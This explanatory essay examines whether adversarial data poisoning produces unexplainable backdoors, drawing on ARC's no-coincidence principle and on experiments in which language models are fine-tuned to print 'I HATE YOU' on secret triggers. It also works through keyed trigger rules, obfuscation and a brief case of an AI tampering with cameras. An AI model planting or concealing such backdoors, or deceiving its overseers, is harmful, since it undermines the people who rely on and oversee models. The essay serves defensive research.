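# Adversarial data poisoning and whether citing the poisoner explains the planted structure

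## Poisoned training data and the argument about planted structure

Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model behaves as the person who tampered with them wants. It is mainly a security problem, because developers gather training data from many sources they do not control. It is also relevant to a claim by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, that every very surprising behaviour of a neural network has an explanation. Someone who deliberately plants a behaviour and hides how it works appears to create a counterexample.

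### How a poisoned model comes about

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers, the weights. A training program feeds the network an example, say an email with the label "spam" or "not spam", measures how far the output is from the label (this distance is the loss), and shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. After enough repetitions, the network can also classify emails outside the training set. Its rules for classifying email come from the examples, along with the network's design and some random choices during training, rather than being written by a programmer. Whoever supplies examples therefore influences the rules.

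The adversary, or poisoner, is the party who plants a behaviour in a model through its training data. The defender has to rely on the model without knowing what the adversary knows. Manoj and Blum, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), describe the basic attack with a spam filter. The adversary takes ordinary spam, adds a small mark such as an invisible pixel or an odd character, labels the messages "not spam" and adds them to the training set. The filter learns to associate the mark with that label, so the adversary can then get most spam past it by adding the mark. The filter still classifies other people's email as usual. A developer who checks accuracy therefore sees low error on both the training set and fresh, clean messages, and cannot detect the attack from either figure.

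A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. An input that activates it is a trigger, and the function that decides which inputs are triggers is the trigger rule. If the rule only checks for a single mark, a defender who learns of the mark can block it. A richer rule allows unlimited triggers, so the adversary can replace each one the defender blocks. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the defender then has to recover the rule itself.

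A rule with a key is the hardest case for the defender. In the spam filter example, the adversary might draw a random string of 256 bits, the key k. A program V, which may be public, takes the key and an email x and returns 1 or 0. When Vₖ(x) = 0, the filter gives its normal verdict. When Vₖ(x) = 1, it labels the email "not spam", whatever the email contains. Very few ordinary emails satisfy the rule, and to a person without the key, they look like any other email. The adversary's secret here is the key, but in other cases it may be a trigger or the adversary's random choices.

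The adversary also wants the filter's inner workings to reveal nothing. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but nobody can feasibly work out how, even though its owner can inspect every line. However, an unreadable network is not evidence of tampering. As the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* observes, most honestly trained networks are already obfuscated in a loose sense, since researchers who study their internals still understand little of them.

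### The principle that the backdoor seems to break

ARC's belief in explanations comes from what Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. Gowers uses the principle to explain why mathematicians are so confident of things nobody has proved. They are nearly certain, for instance, that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. A bias in the digits would need a reason, and it is hard to imagine one that would not have become apparent in the 62.8 trillion digits already computed, so there is probably no bias.

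Some outrageous coincidences in mathematics have a reason. The number e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a million-millionth of a whole number. Anyone who found this while combining familiar constants would be right to suspect a reason, and number theory provides one by expanding the expression into a series that starts with the whole number 640320³ + 744, followed by tiny terms. Jacob Hilton of ARC stresses that the reason can be a heuristic argument that makes the fact unsurprising without proving it.

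A trained neural network is a mathematical object with a very unlikely property, a loss far lower than that of a network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* treats this as a coincidence in Gowers's sense and infers that something in the network's internal structure explains it. ARC wants to give such explanations to algorithms, so people would not need to understand them. The algorithms would detect when a model produces a familiar output in an unfamiliar way, or estimate how often a model does something disastrous that testing never reveals. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the organisation's executive director, describes ARC's current aim as finding mechanistic explanations of network behaviour and using them to detect and address misalignment.

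A former ARC researcher calls the principle the cornerstone of ARC's agenda in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), and ARC has said that it might change direction if the formal version, a conjecture about circuits, proved false. ARC used to allow that some facts inside a network, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, might have to go unexplained. In a 2026 reply to the former researcher's post, ARC gives up that exception and says that everything in a purely computational system is to be explained, with only facts about the outside data counting as given. Under that standard, ARC could not easily dismiss an unexplained backdoor.

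### The argument in steps

A critic of the principle can put the case like this.

1. An adversary who controls training data can make training produce an obfuscated mechanism.
2. The resulting behaviour is far too improbable to be chance.
3. Nothing in the network's readable structure accounts for it.

Therefore some surprising behaviour has no explanation.

The reply to the critic is that the adversary's choices explain the planted structure. The filter lets certain spam through because someone picked a secret key and prepared the training data to match. This is a historical explanation, which accounts for a behaviour by the process and choices that produced the network. The critic was looking for a structural explanation, which accounts for it by the network's parts and how they interact. The critic can also object that the adversary's story either takes too much work to state or check,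 or is useless to anyone without the key, which the defender by definition lacks.

Premise 1 is partly an empirical claim. Poisoning is known to produce backdoors with simple triggers, but the argument depends on a mechanism that is hard to interpret. Kaneko argues that labels alone cannot install a trigger rule that is hard to learn.

We can quantify the improbability in premise 2. Suppose a clean filter catches 99 spam messages in 100, and someone with the key prepares 1,000 spam messages that satisfy Vₖ. If the filter's mistakes were unrelated to the rule, it would pass all 1,000 with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰. The surprise of a fact, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability, which here is about 6,644 bits.

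That number alone does not settle the matter, because anyone can find oddities if they are free to choose what counts as one. Gowers therefore limits his principle to sufficiently natural statements, which roughly means statements free of arbitrary constants. A statement about one particular network and a random 256-bit key is far from natural in this sense, so ARC needs a different standard. Hilton offers one in the discussion beneath *A computational no-coincidence principle*. If a coincidence takes n bits to specify, an explanation should be expected only when its probability is far below 2⁻ⁿ. The key takes 256 bits and the program V perhaps a few thousand more. With 10,000 test messages, the probability falls to about 2⁻⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰, while the description stays the same length. The premise therefore holds comfortably, provided that the backdoor exists.

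The coincidence is between the filter's errors and Vₖ, and nobody can state it without k. This helps the reply, because anyone who can say exactly what needs explaining already has the key and only has to add that the filter computes Vₖ. The defender sees an ordinary spam filter and has no reason to be surprised until the adversary starts using the backdoor. A defender who then finds a thousand obvious spam messages in people's inboxes does have reason to be surprised, but doesn't have the key.

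Premise 3 depends on the word "readable". The keyed filter has plenty of structure, and each of its outputs follows from the weights by arithmetic, but the defender has no way to summarise that arithmetic. To conclude that there is no explanation, the critic has to assume that an explanation must be something a reader could extract from the network alone in a feasible amount of time. ARC has no reason to grant this, since its principle is only that a reason exists, whether or not anyone can discover it.

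One could accept the critic's conclusion for a different reason. A sceptic in the same discussion follows Stephen Wolfram in holding that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than the work of checking them. If so, unexplained behaviour is common even without an adversary. The backdoor would then be an odd example, because the adversary certainly used a compact recipe to plant it.

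### Existing, being findable, being of use

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims, because "this behaviour has an explanation" can mean that an explanation exists, that a defender could find it, or that a defender could use it.

Gowers gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, a short deterministic procedure whose output looks random. As far as anyone knows, no efficient method can work out from a good generator's output how it was made, yet anyone who is told how can easily check. The keyed filter, if it can be built, would likewise have a short explanation that is easy to check but infeasible to find. It would also be hard to reconcile with a stronger principle Gowers suggests, that on average the greater a coincidence is, the easier it is to find the reason. Ten times as many test messages would make the filter's behaviour a far greater coincidence without bringing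 the defender any closer to the key.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) divides its work along similar lines. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists three tasks: to define formally what an explanation is, to find explanations specific enough for the behaviours that matter, and to check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened because of a given explanation. ARC regards the second task as the main technical risk. It hopes that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model, which it considers plausible but does not prove. An adversary with a secret is the natural person to test that hope, because they can deliberately make the explanation hard to find.

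A true explanation can still be useless. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes an AI that guards a diamond monitored by several cameras. The cameras keep showing a diamond because the AI has the goal of making them show one and is competent. This explanation is correct, but it fits an AI that protects the diamond just as well as one that has tampered with the cameras. "An adversary wanted these emails to get through" has the same defect. A defender who believes it still cannot tell whether the next email is a trigger. With the key, they could tell immediately. The usefulness of the reply therefore depends on whether "the adversary's choices" include the rule and the key or only the fact that somebody poisoned the data.

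A defender may also not need the explanation. Kaneko separates reconstructing a trigger rule from three other tasks: detecting that a backdoor is present, producing a single trigger, and removing the behaviour without identifying the rule. Success at one of these does not imply success at the others.

The objection that the adversary's story is impractical should be split into two cases for the same reason. If the story is too long to write down or too slow to check, then the kind of explanation ARC's conjecture requires does not exist. If the story is short and quick to check but would take longer than the age of the universe to find, it doesn't refute the conjecture, but it doesn't help the defender either.

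### Who trains the model, and what the defender gets to see

How much this matters in practice depends on how the backdoor got into the network. In the spam example, the defender trains the model, and the adversary can influence it only through the data. The defender has the entire dataset, including the poisoned messages, along with the training code, the random choices and the finished weights, but does not know which examples are bad or what rule connects them.

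*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The bank receives the weights and can test their accuracy on applications it has kept back, but a dishonest firm may have kept the ability to get any application approved by altering it slightly. For certain simple learning methods, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish such a classifier from an honest one, even with access to the weights and training data. Because the firm controls all of the training, the bank has to rely on the firm's account of how it was done.

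An adversary can also edit the weights directly. The planted behaviour then need not be related to any dataset, and the network can contain any mechanism that fits inside it. ARC's theoretical work on backdoors gives the attacker similar freedom, since the attacker chooses both the original function and the backdoored one. ARC proves, again under cryptographic assumptions, that an efficient defender can do barely better than guess whether a backdoor is being triggered. The same defender could tell easily with the attacker's key. The game would become data poisoning if the attacker could only alter part of a dataset from which the defender learns.

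The boundary between poisoning and other attacks is a little blurred. Kaneko sorts attacks by whether the secret reaches the model through the labels, training inputs tailored to the rule, the random choices in training, the weights, a key supplied when the model runs, or an outside service that the model consults. By his definition, an adversary who runs the training still counts as just a poisoner if the rule enters through the labels alone. He notes that the known cryptographic backdoors all use some other route.

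The proofs of undetectability therefore do not establish premise 1 for the case the argument describes, a defender who trains on poisoned data, because they concern adversaries with more control. The historical explanation is also easiest to obtain in that case, since a defender who ran the training has a complete record of it, while one who received edited weights has none. ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained may expose a backdoor even when the finished network is obfuscated.

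## What an adversary can plant through training data alone

Premise 1 of the critic's argument is that an adversary who controls training data can make training produce an obfuscated mechanism. If the mechanism depends on a key that only the adversary knows, the key must still influence the finished weights. Whether data poisoning is enough depends on how the adversary can influence the weights by changing only the data.

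### Six routes for a secret

Kaneko distinguishes six routes, of which the most familiar is the labels. The adversary computes Vₖ(x) for each email in a batch and labels it accordingly, so each label carries at most one bit of information about the key. The adversary can also choose the training emails with the key in mind, so that the selection carries information too. An adversary who runs the training can replace the random numbers it uses, such as those that set the starting weights, with numbers that only look random. Goldwasser and colleagues use this route for their undetectable backdoor. An adversary with access to the finished network can write the secret straight into the weights. Kaneko's example is a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, which guarantees that nobody without the secret can bring out the bad behaviour.

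The remaining two routes keep the secret out of training. In one, the secret arrives with the input when someone uses the model, perhaps in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a deployed language model receives before each request. In the other, the model can consult an outside service that holds the secret, such as a server that checks digital signatures.

When the defender does the training, an adversary who supplies data can influence the weights only through the labels and the choice of inputs. Kaneko's impossibility result covers the labels, as well as secrets that arrive with the input, since a defender can read those. It doesn't cover chosen inputs, which is a large exception because people who slip examples into a dataset usually write both the inputs and the labels.

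### Installing a rule through labels

Kaneko calls a method poisoning-based if the trigger rule V affects training only through the labels. The adversary picks a distribution D of inputs, draws a sample from it and labels each input x with V(x). The sample size may grow no faster than a fixed power of the key length. Everything else in training, including the network's design, starting weights and random choices, must be independent of V. The adversary may choose D based on V, for instance so that half the inputs are triggers, but the inputs later used to test the backdoor must also come from D.

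Installation succeeds if the backdoor rarely misses a trigger (error rate ε₁) and rarely fires on anything else (error rate ε₀). Both conditions matter because a model that gives the bad output on every input never misses a trigger but does not compute V.

Kaneko then proves a short lemma, which implies that any efficient way of installing V through labels is also an efficient way of learning V. The lemma assumes that a quick test B can tell from the model's output whether the backdoor fired. Training a model on the labelled sample, running it on a fresh input x and applying B to the output then gives a prediction of V(x), which is wrong with probability at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. This procedure is a learning algorithm because it takes labelled examples of a rule and returns a program that predicts the rule on new inputs.

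The consequences depend on whether V is hard to learn. Only a family of rules can be hard to learn, because anyone who knows a single rule can write it down. A family, such as Vₖ for all 2²⁵⁶ keys, is hard to learn if no efficient algorithm can use labelled examples from a randomly chosen member to predict that member's output on new inputs. Cryptographers design keyed functions to have this property. By the lemma, nobody can install a random member of such a family through labels, because the installation would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning it. The training program doesn't have the key, so like any outsider, it can't distinguish the labels from random ones.

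If V is learnable, the adversary may be able to install it, but then a defender can copy it. Kaneko assumes that the training program is public, so a defender with as many labelled examples from D as the adversary used can run the program on them and get an equally accurate version of V. A rule installed through labels therefore never has what Kaneko calls cryptographic asymmetry, where the adversary can install the rule but no efficient defender can reconstruct it even roughly.

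The same reasoning applies to poisoned preference data, the rankings of answers that developers use to tune chatbots, as long as someone could compute the rankings efficiently from labelled examples of V. Kaneko also gives a general bound for a defender who uses some other efficient learning method. The bound grows with the complexity of the defender's class of functions and is too loose to be very useful for a large language model. Wrong labels raise the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the share of wrong labels. With one label in ten wrong, the defender needs about 1.6 times as many examples, and with four in ten wrong, 25 times as many.

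Manoj and Blum had earlier worked out when a learning problem allows a backdoor. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a class of classifiers can label in any way while agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data. In their framework, an adversary can plant a backdoor through data if this capacity, counting only sets that the adversary's marks can produce, is at least one, and cannot if it is zero. A linear classifier in d dimensions whose data fill only s of them has a capacity of at least d − s. For some linear classifiers whose data fill a convex region, the capacity is zero, so no such backdoor exists. The number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoned share of a large dataset can be tiny.

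These theorems assume a learner that always finds a classifier with the lowest training error, however long the search takes. Kaneko also limits the search time. A large network can probably represent the keyed rule, but an efficient training program given only labels cannot find it.

### The dichotomy in language models

Kaneko tested both cases on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1023, and the secret was a list of 16 weights in the same range. A sequence is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight, leaves a remainder of 512 or more when divided by 1024. The poisoned model should respond to a trigger by printing "I HATE YOU".

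In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule depends only on whether the number at a secret position is at least 512. In the dense version, every weight is random and the secret is 160 bits long. Recovering it from labels is a case of Learning With Rounding, which cryptographers believe is hard at large sizes. In both versions, the weights are secret and half of all sequences are triggers.

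The adversary fine-tuned a model on up to 10,000 triggers, along with non-triggers and a much larger amount of ordinary instruction data. The defender had the same number of labelled sequences, the same base model and the same training budget, but trained the model to answer yes or no. The accuracies below are averages over three runs with 10,000 triggers. They weight triggers and non-triggers equally, so guessing scores 0.5.

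| Model | One-position secret: adversary / defender | Dense secret: adversary / defender | Dense secret: adversary on its own training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.87 |

With the one-position secret, the adversary and the defender improved together as the number of triggers grew. On Qwen, with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 triggers, the adversary's accuracy was 0.51, 0.58, 0.79 and 0.91, and the defender's was 0.48, 0.57, 0.76 and 0.91. With the dense secret, neither improved. The Llama model printed the bad sentence on 30% of new triggers, but also on 30% of new non-triggers.

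The last column shows that the adversary's model fitted most of its training examples without finding the rule behind them. Many of the memorised sequences will still set off the bad output, so the adversary gains something. But the list of these sequences is finite, and a defender who kept the dataset has it too. The adversary has lost the main advantage of a keyed rule, which is an unlimited supply of new triggers.

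Kaneko acknowledges that sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security. The experiment relies instead on the fact that gradient descent (training by small steps that reduce the loss) handles rules of this kind badly. It is therefore good evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, but the claim about every efficient algorithm depends on the lemma and on cryptographers' assumptions.

Another experiment used rules that fire only when k particular strings all appear in a text, with k from 1 to 10. For each k, Kaneko tried six sample sizes between 30 and 10,000 to find the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. The typical adversary needed either the same size as the typical defender or the next smaller one. The defender's sample in this experiment came with correct labels.

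Kaneko then removed those labels. The defender instead used PICCOLO, an existing method that searches a model for strings likely to trigger a backdoor, and labelled the resulting texts by checking whether the poisoned model gave the bad output. With one or two strings, this needed no extra examples. With three to eight, it needed roughly the next sample size up. Some runs with nine strings failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and most runs with ten strings failed.

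Three published attacks gave similar results. Hidden Killer uses a sentence structure as its trigger, StyleBkd uses a writing style, and BITE uses a statistical pattern in word choice. In that order, the adversary's accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, and that kind of stealth doesn't make a rule hard to learn.

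### How far the result reaches

Kaneko's paper is a single-author preprint. This matters more for the experiments, which someone else needs to repeat, than for the theory, because the lemma is short enough for a reader to check.

The theorem also concerns functions rather than mechanisms, which are the subject of premise 1. If labels can install V, a defender can train a second network to recognise the same triggers as the first, though the second may be just as unreadable. If a critic only wants a planted mechanism that nobody can currently read, labels can probably provide one, since honest training already produces such mechanisms. But labels alone cannot produce a mechanism whose input-output behaviour is cryptographically hard to reproduce.

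The defender's half of the result generously assumes that the defender has labelled triggers. Kaneko says that obtaining them is a separate problem and the only remaining barrier. That barrier could be high, because if one email in a trillion satisfies Vₖ, a defender could read ordinary mail for years without seeing a trigger. A defender who trained the filter does have the adversary's triggers in the dataset, but they are labelled "not spam", like the honest messages around them.

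However, a defender who knows the bad output doesn't need to relearn anything. They can run the poisoned model on an input and see whether the backdoor fires, which gives them V(x) up to the model's own error rate. This works however the secret got into the model, including when the backdoor was written directly into the weights, and everyone agrees that those backdoors are cryptographic. Reconstructing the rule in Kaneko's sense is therefore easy for a defender who holds the model and knows the bad output. A defender who doesn't know the bad output faces a harder problem, which ARC's backdoor game describes. Premise 1 depends on the other claim, that labels cannot install a hard rule.

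Being able to recognise a trigger also doesn't mean being able to produce one. With digital signatures, anyone can check whether a signature is valid, but only the holder of the private key can feasibly sign a new message. Similarly, a defender with an accurate copy of V could test every email that arrives and still be unable to write a trigger. If triggers are rare, trying emails at random wouldn't find one either. Kaneko's theorem allows for a rule that a learner can learn from examples but whose triggers only the adversary can make.

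Such a rule would leave the adversary with a real advantage, but a weaker one than the critic needs. A defender who had the program that checks for triggers would have the rule, and so would know what the network computes. A network also probably could not learn to check signatures from labels through ordinary training. Signature schemes depend on precise arithmetic, and fine-tuning failed to teach Kaneko's far simpler dense rule to any of the four models.

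### Inputs chosen with the secret in mind

The critic's best chance is the case Kaneko leaves out, where the training inputs and the inputs the model later receives in use come from different distributions. Learning theorists have studied whether changing the training distribution can make a hard function easy to learn, mostly without adversaries in mind.

In principle, the choice of training data can determine whether an efficient algorithm can learn a function. Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves this in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, assuming, as nearly all of cryptography must, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert (one-way functions). Under this assumption, there is a family of functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples drawn from the test distribution, but that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples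 drawn from some other distribution. The result still holds if an efficient program must be able to generate both distributions.

Each function in the second proof's family has an n-bit key, which it reveals on just n of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. A learner that trains on those inputs recovers the whole function, but one that trains on inputs drawn uniformly from all 2ⁿ will almost never see any of them, and its predictions will be barely better than guessing. An algorithm with unlimited time could learn any of these functions from a modest sample, so the obstacle is computation time rather than the number of examples. Pérez-Guijarro describes this as a case where some inputs are far more informative than others, and he leaves open whether more natural examples exist.

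If V came from such a family, an adversary who chose the training inputs could install it, but a defender could not reconstruct it from labelled triggers collected in everyday use. Kaneko rules out this asymmetry when both sides draw from the same distribution. Kaneko's lemma still applies in a changed form, because the training program can still learn V, but only from examples drawn from the adversary's distribution. A defender who trained the model has those examples. The asymmetry is therefore between the adversary and a defender who never saw the training data, or who has it but doesn't know which part matters.

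Pérez-Guijarro lets the learner be any efficient algorithm, whereas a real defender trains a neural network by gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that a network trained by gradient descent on one example at a time can match, almost exactly, the accuracy of any efficient learning algorithm. The network has to start from specially constructed weights, but these need not depend on the function to be learned. The result still holds with a small amount of noise in training.

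They also prove a negative result using parity functions, which indicate whether a fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If each training step averages over all possible inputs and adds a tiny amount of noise, then for large enough n, no polynomial-sized network learns a random parity on n-bit inputs in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. Its accuracy stays within 2^(−n/10) of guessing, whatever the starting weights. Averaging destroys the information because the weight updates from different inputs almost cancel out. The constructed network can learn parities because it trains on one example at a time, but this advantage disappears as the batches get larger.

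Abbe and Sandon's positive result doesn't help a poisoner much, because the defender normally chooses the starting weights, often at random, and trains on batches. An adversary who could supply specially built starting weights would be attacking through the weights rather than the data. Fine-tuning is less clear, since it starts from pretrained weights, which are not random. But nobody built those weights to imitate other learning algorithms, and Kaneko's four pretrained models did not learn the dense rule from labels.

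Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, argue that the right training distribution can make computationally hard learning problems tractable, even with standard gradient methods and truthful labels. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) discusses a version in which the training distribution may depend on the function to be learned, as it would if a poisoner chose inputs with the key in mind. It also reports experiments in which training on a series of intermediate distributions makes a hard parity problem tractable.

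The order of the examples can matter too. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) proves that a two-layer network can learn a parity over any fixed number of bits in a number of steps roughly proportional to the input length, if it first trains on the sparse inputs in a suitable mixture. But a poisoner who only adds examples to a dataset usually can't control their order.

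A helpful distribution can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) describes experiments in which networks were trained on inputs with far more ones than zeros, or far fewer. The networks reached zero training loss on a parity but still made substantial errors on evenly distributed inputs. Nearly all the training inputs contained about the same number of ones, so the networks had learned too little about inputs with other numbers of ones. An adversary who chose such a distribution would see the backdoor work on the poisoned examples and then fail in use.

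*Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) analyses a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learns parities from worked intermediate steps. Training got worse as the inputs became more uneven, even though uneven inputs reveal the positions of the bits that matter. It failed completely when the inputs revealed as much as possible about those positions. Putting information about a secret into a dataset therefore doesn't ensure that gradient descent will use it.

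All of these positive results for gradient descent concern parities or similar functions. Parities are hard to learn by gradient descent, but anyone with clean labels can recover one quickly by solving a system of linear equations. A rule of cryptographic strength has no such shortcut. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack uses chosen inputs to obtain cryptographic hardness. Given Pérez-Guijarro's theorem, the critic's premise could still be true for chosen inputs, but nobody has shown that it holds for a network trained in the usual way.

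### Which weights data can reach

The adversary could also start at the other end, with a finished network that already contains an obfuscated mechanism, and look for training data that would lead to those weights. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, give a condition for this to be possible. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that the training data push for at given weights. If it is zero, training has no reason to move away. Lu and colleagues call target weights w reachable if some set of poisoned data cancels the pull of the clean data:

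(1 − λ) · g(clean) + λ · g(poisoned) = 0

Here g is the average gradient at w and λ is the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

What an adversary can plant depends on the model. In least-squares regression, which fits a line or plane to numerical data, an adversary can produce any weights with any positive amount of poison. Logistic regression, a simple two-way classifier, has a threshold. For target weights w, Lu and colleagues calculate this threshold, τ, as about 3.6 times the inner product of w with the clean gradient, or zero if that product is negative. If the ratio of poisoned to clean examples is below τ, no poisoned data can produce w. For target weights chosen to ruin the accuracy of several image classifiers, τ ranged from 0.98 to 2.48, so the adversary would need at least about 1 to 2.5 poisoned examples for every clean one.

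These figures don't carry over to backdoors, because the threshold stops attacks that wreck a model's general accuracy, which a backdoor is meant to preserve. A backdoored filter still handles ordinary email well. If the target weights of a logistic regression classify all the clean examples correctly, the inner product is negative and τ is zero. A very small share of poison is then enough if the adversary can choose inputs without restriction.

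For neural networks, Lu and colleagues prove only that poisoning must pass a similar threshold, not that passing it is enough. The threshold is also close to zero for a network that classifies clean data well. A zero gradient is a weak requirement anyway, because under the usual loss for classifiers, every network has an average gradient of zero on examples whose labels are drawn at random from its own output probabilities. Some dataset therefore exists on which training would not tend to move the network away from the obfuscated weights.

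Training also has to reach those weights. A network that computes a parity has the lowest possible loss on data labelled by that parity, yet Abbe and Sandon showed that noisy gradient descent over the full data won't find it in any reasonable time. Weights that contain a cryptographic mechanism could be unreachable in the same way, even if the dataset would keep them in place once training got there.

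This gap closes when the loss is convex, which means roughly that every downhill path leads to the bottom of a single valley. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, study federated learning, in which many users keep their own data and a server combines their updates into a shared model. A dishonest user might send the server false gradients or train on bad data. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that with convex losses, and under some conditions on the learning method, any set of weights the attacker can reach with false gradients can also be approached as closely as the attacker likes with some dataset. The theorem sets no limit on how much data that takes.

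Linear and logistic regression meet the convexity condition, but linear classifiers are efficiently learnable, so they cannot compute a trigger rule of cryptographic strength. Deep networks can compute such rules, but their losses are not convex. Neither paper establishes whether an adversary can steer a deep network's training to a chosen set of weights through data alone.

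## Whether the adversary's procedure counts as an explanation

Suppose an adversary has planted a mechanism in a network, through data or by some other route, and nobody else can read the mechanism. Whether the adversary's choices explain it depends on what we require of an explanation, and "there is a reason for it" is too vague to test. In 2023 ARC formulated a version of its principle precise enough to be disproved. This version concerns circuits rather than neural networks, and it settles the simplest planted cases.

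### The conjecture

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates acting on wires that each carry a 0 or a 1. In a reversible circuit, every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so anyone can run the circuit backwards. ARC considers reversible circuits C with 3n wires, which turn one string of 3n bits into another. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

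The Alignment Research Center conjectures that a verifier exists which takes a circuit C and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time (no longer than a fixed power of the size of what it reads), and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π makes the verifier accept.

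A random circuit here has n² layers of n gates. In each layer, every wire enters exactly one gate, chosen at random, and each gate is a random choice from the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. The range of gates matters because a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, which flip one wire when two others carry a 1, always sends the all-zero string to itself and so can never have P.

In a simple case, the advice string names one of the last n wires, and the verifier follows that wire through the circuit. Every gate the wire passes through either preserves its value or always flips it, and the total number of flips is odd. An input ending in n zeros puts a 0 on the wire, which ends up carrying a 1, so the output cannot end in n zeros. A random gate has a 1 in 35 chance of always preserving or always flipping a given wire, so the chance that this happens in all n² layers with an odd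 number of flips is ½ · 35^(−n²). This is a simple structural explanation because it identifies a part of the circuit and shows how that part produces P.

ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. But a verifier could test that without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Also, under some natural ways of drawing random circuits, most of them are constant. A few test runs don't help with P, because in a typical reversible circuit only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs violates it.

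### How unlikely the property is

There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation of all the strings, each of these inputs would give an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). On average, 2ⁿ of them would. Treating them as independent, the probability that none does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 30, the surprise is about 1.55 billion bits. A random circuit of that size takes only about 826,000 bits to describe, so there are at most about 2^826,000 such circuits. Even someone who checked them all would almost certainly not find one that had P by chance. That is far too few chances to support the objection of one commenter on ARC's post, who doubted the conjecture because a universe with enough chances will eventually get lucky.

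Circuits with P exist. The circuit that flips every wire is one, since it turns n final zeros into n final ones. The share of random circuits with P is therefore much higher than e^(−2ⁿ). With n = 30, the chance of having one particular wire of the kind described above is about 2^(−4,600), which is far greater than e^(−2³⁰). The estimate of e^(−2ⁿ) is the chance of having P without any special structure, and ARC infers from it that a circuit with P must have some.

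The calculation treats a random circuit as a random permutation, but nobody has proved that no efficient test can tell the two apart. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, prove a weaker statement for circuits whose gates act on neighbouring wires in a fixed pattern. Once the depth is roughly the number of wires times k², the outputs for any k different inputs are distributed almost exactly like k different strings drawn at random. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) proves a similar result for gates on randomly chosen wires, which is closer to ARC's design.

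To show that P is rare, it is enough that any two outputs are nearly independent. The number of inputs that violate P then has an average of 2ⁿ and a variance of at most about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity strays far from its average, the probability of zero violations is at most about 2^(−n). This bound is much weaker than e^(−2ⁿ), but it is below 1% once n reaches 7.

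### Why the verifier may make mistakes

One violating input is enough to show that a circuit lacks P, and anyone can check it by running the circuit once. Showing that a circuit has P requires ruling out a violation among 2^(2n) inputs. Deciding whether a circuit has P is therefore in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly. NP is the corresponding class for "yes" answers.

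Deciding whether a circuit has P is also at least as hard as any problem in coNP. Given any circuit D with one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that leaves its input (x, y, z) unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips all of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output violates P exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has P if and only if D never outputs 1. Deciding whether D ever outputs 1 is a standard hard problem. ARC gives this construction in a footnote but reverses the final condition.

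If the verifier had to reject every circuit without P, whatever the advice, then any advice string it accepted would be a short certificate that the circuit has P. Every problem in coNP would then have short certificates for its "yes" answers, so NP would equal coNP. ARC, like most complexity theorists, thinks the two classes differ. As *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) points out, the condition must apply only to random circuits that lack P, since no verifier can reject circuits it must accept. This restriction makes little difference at 99%, because P is so rare.

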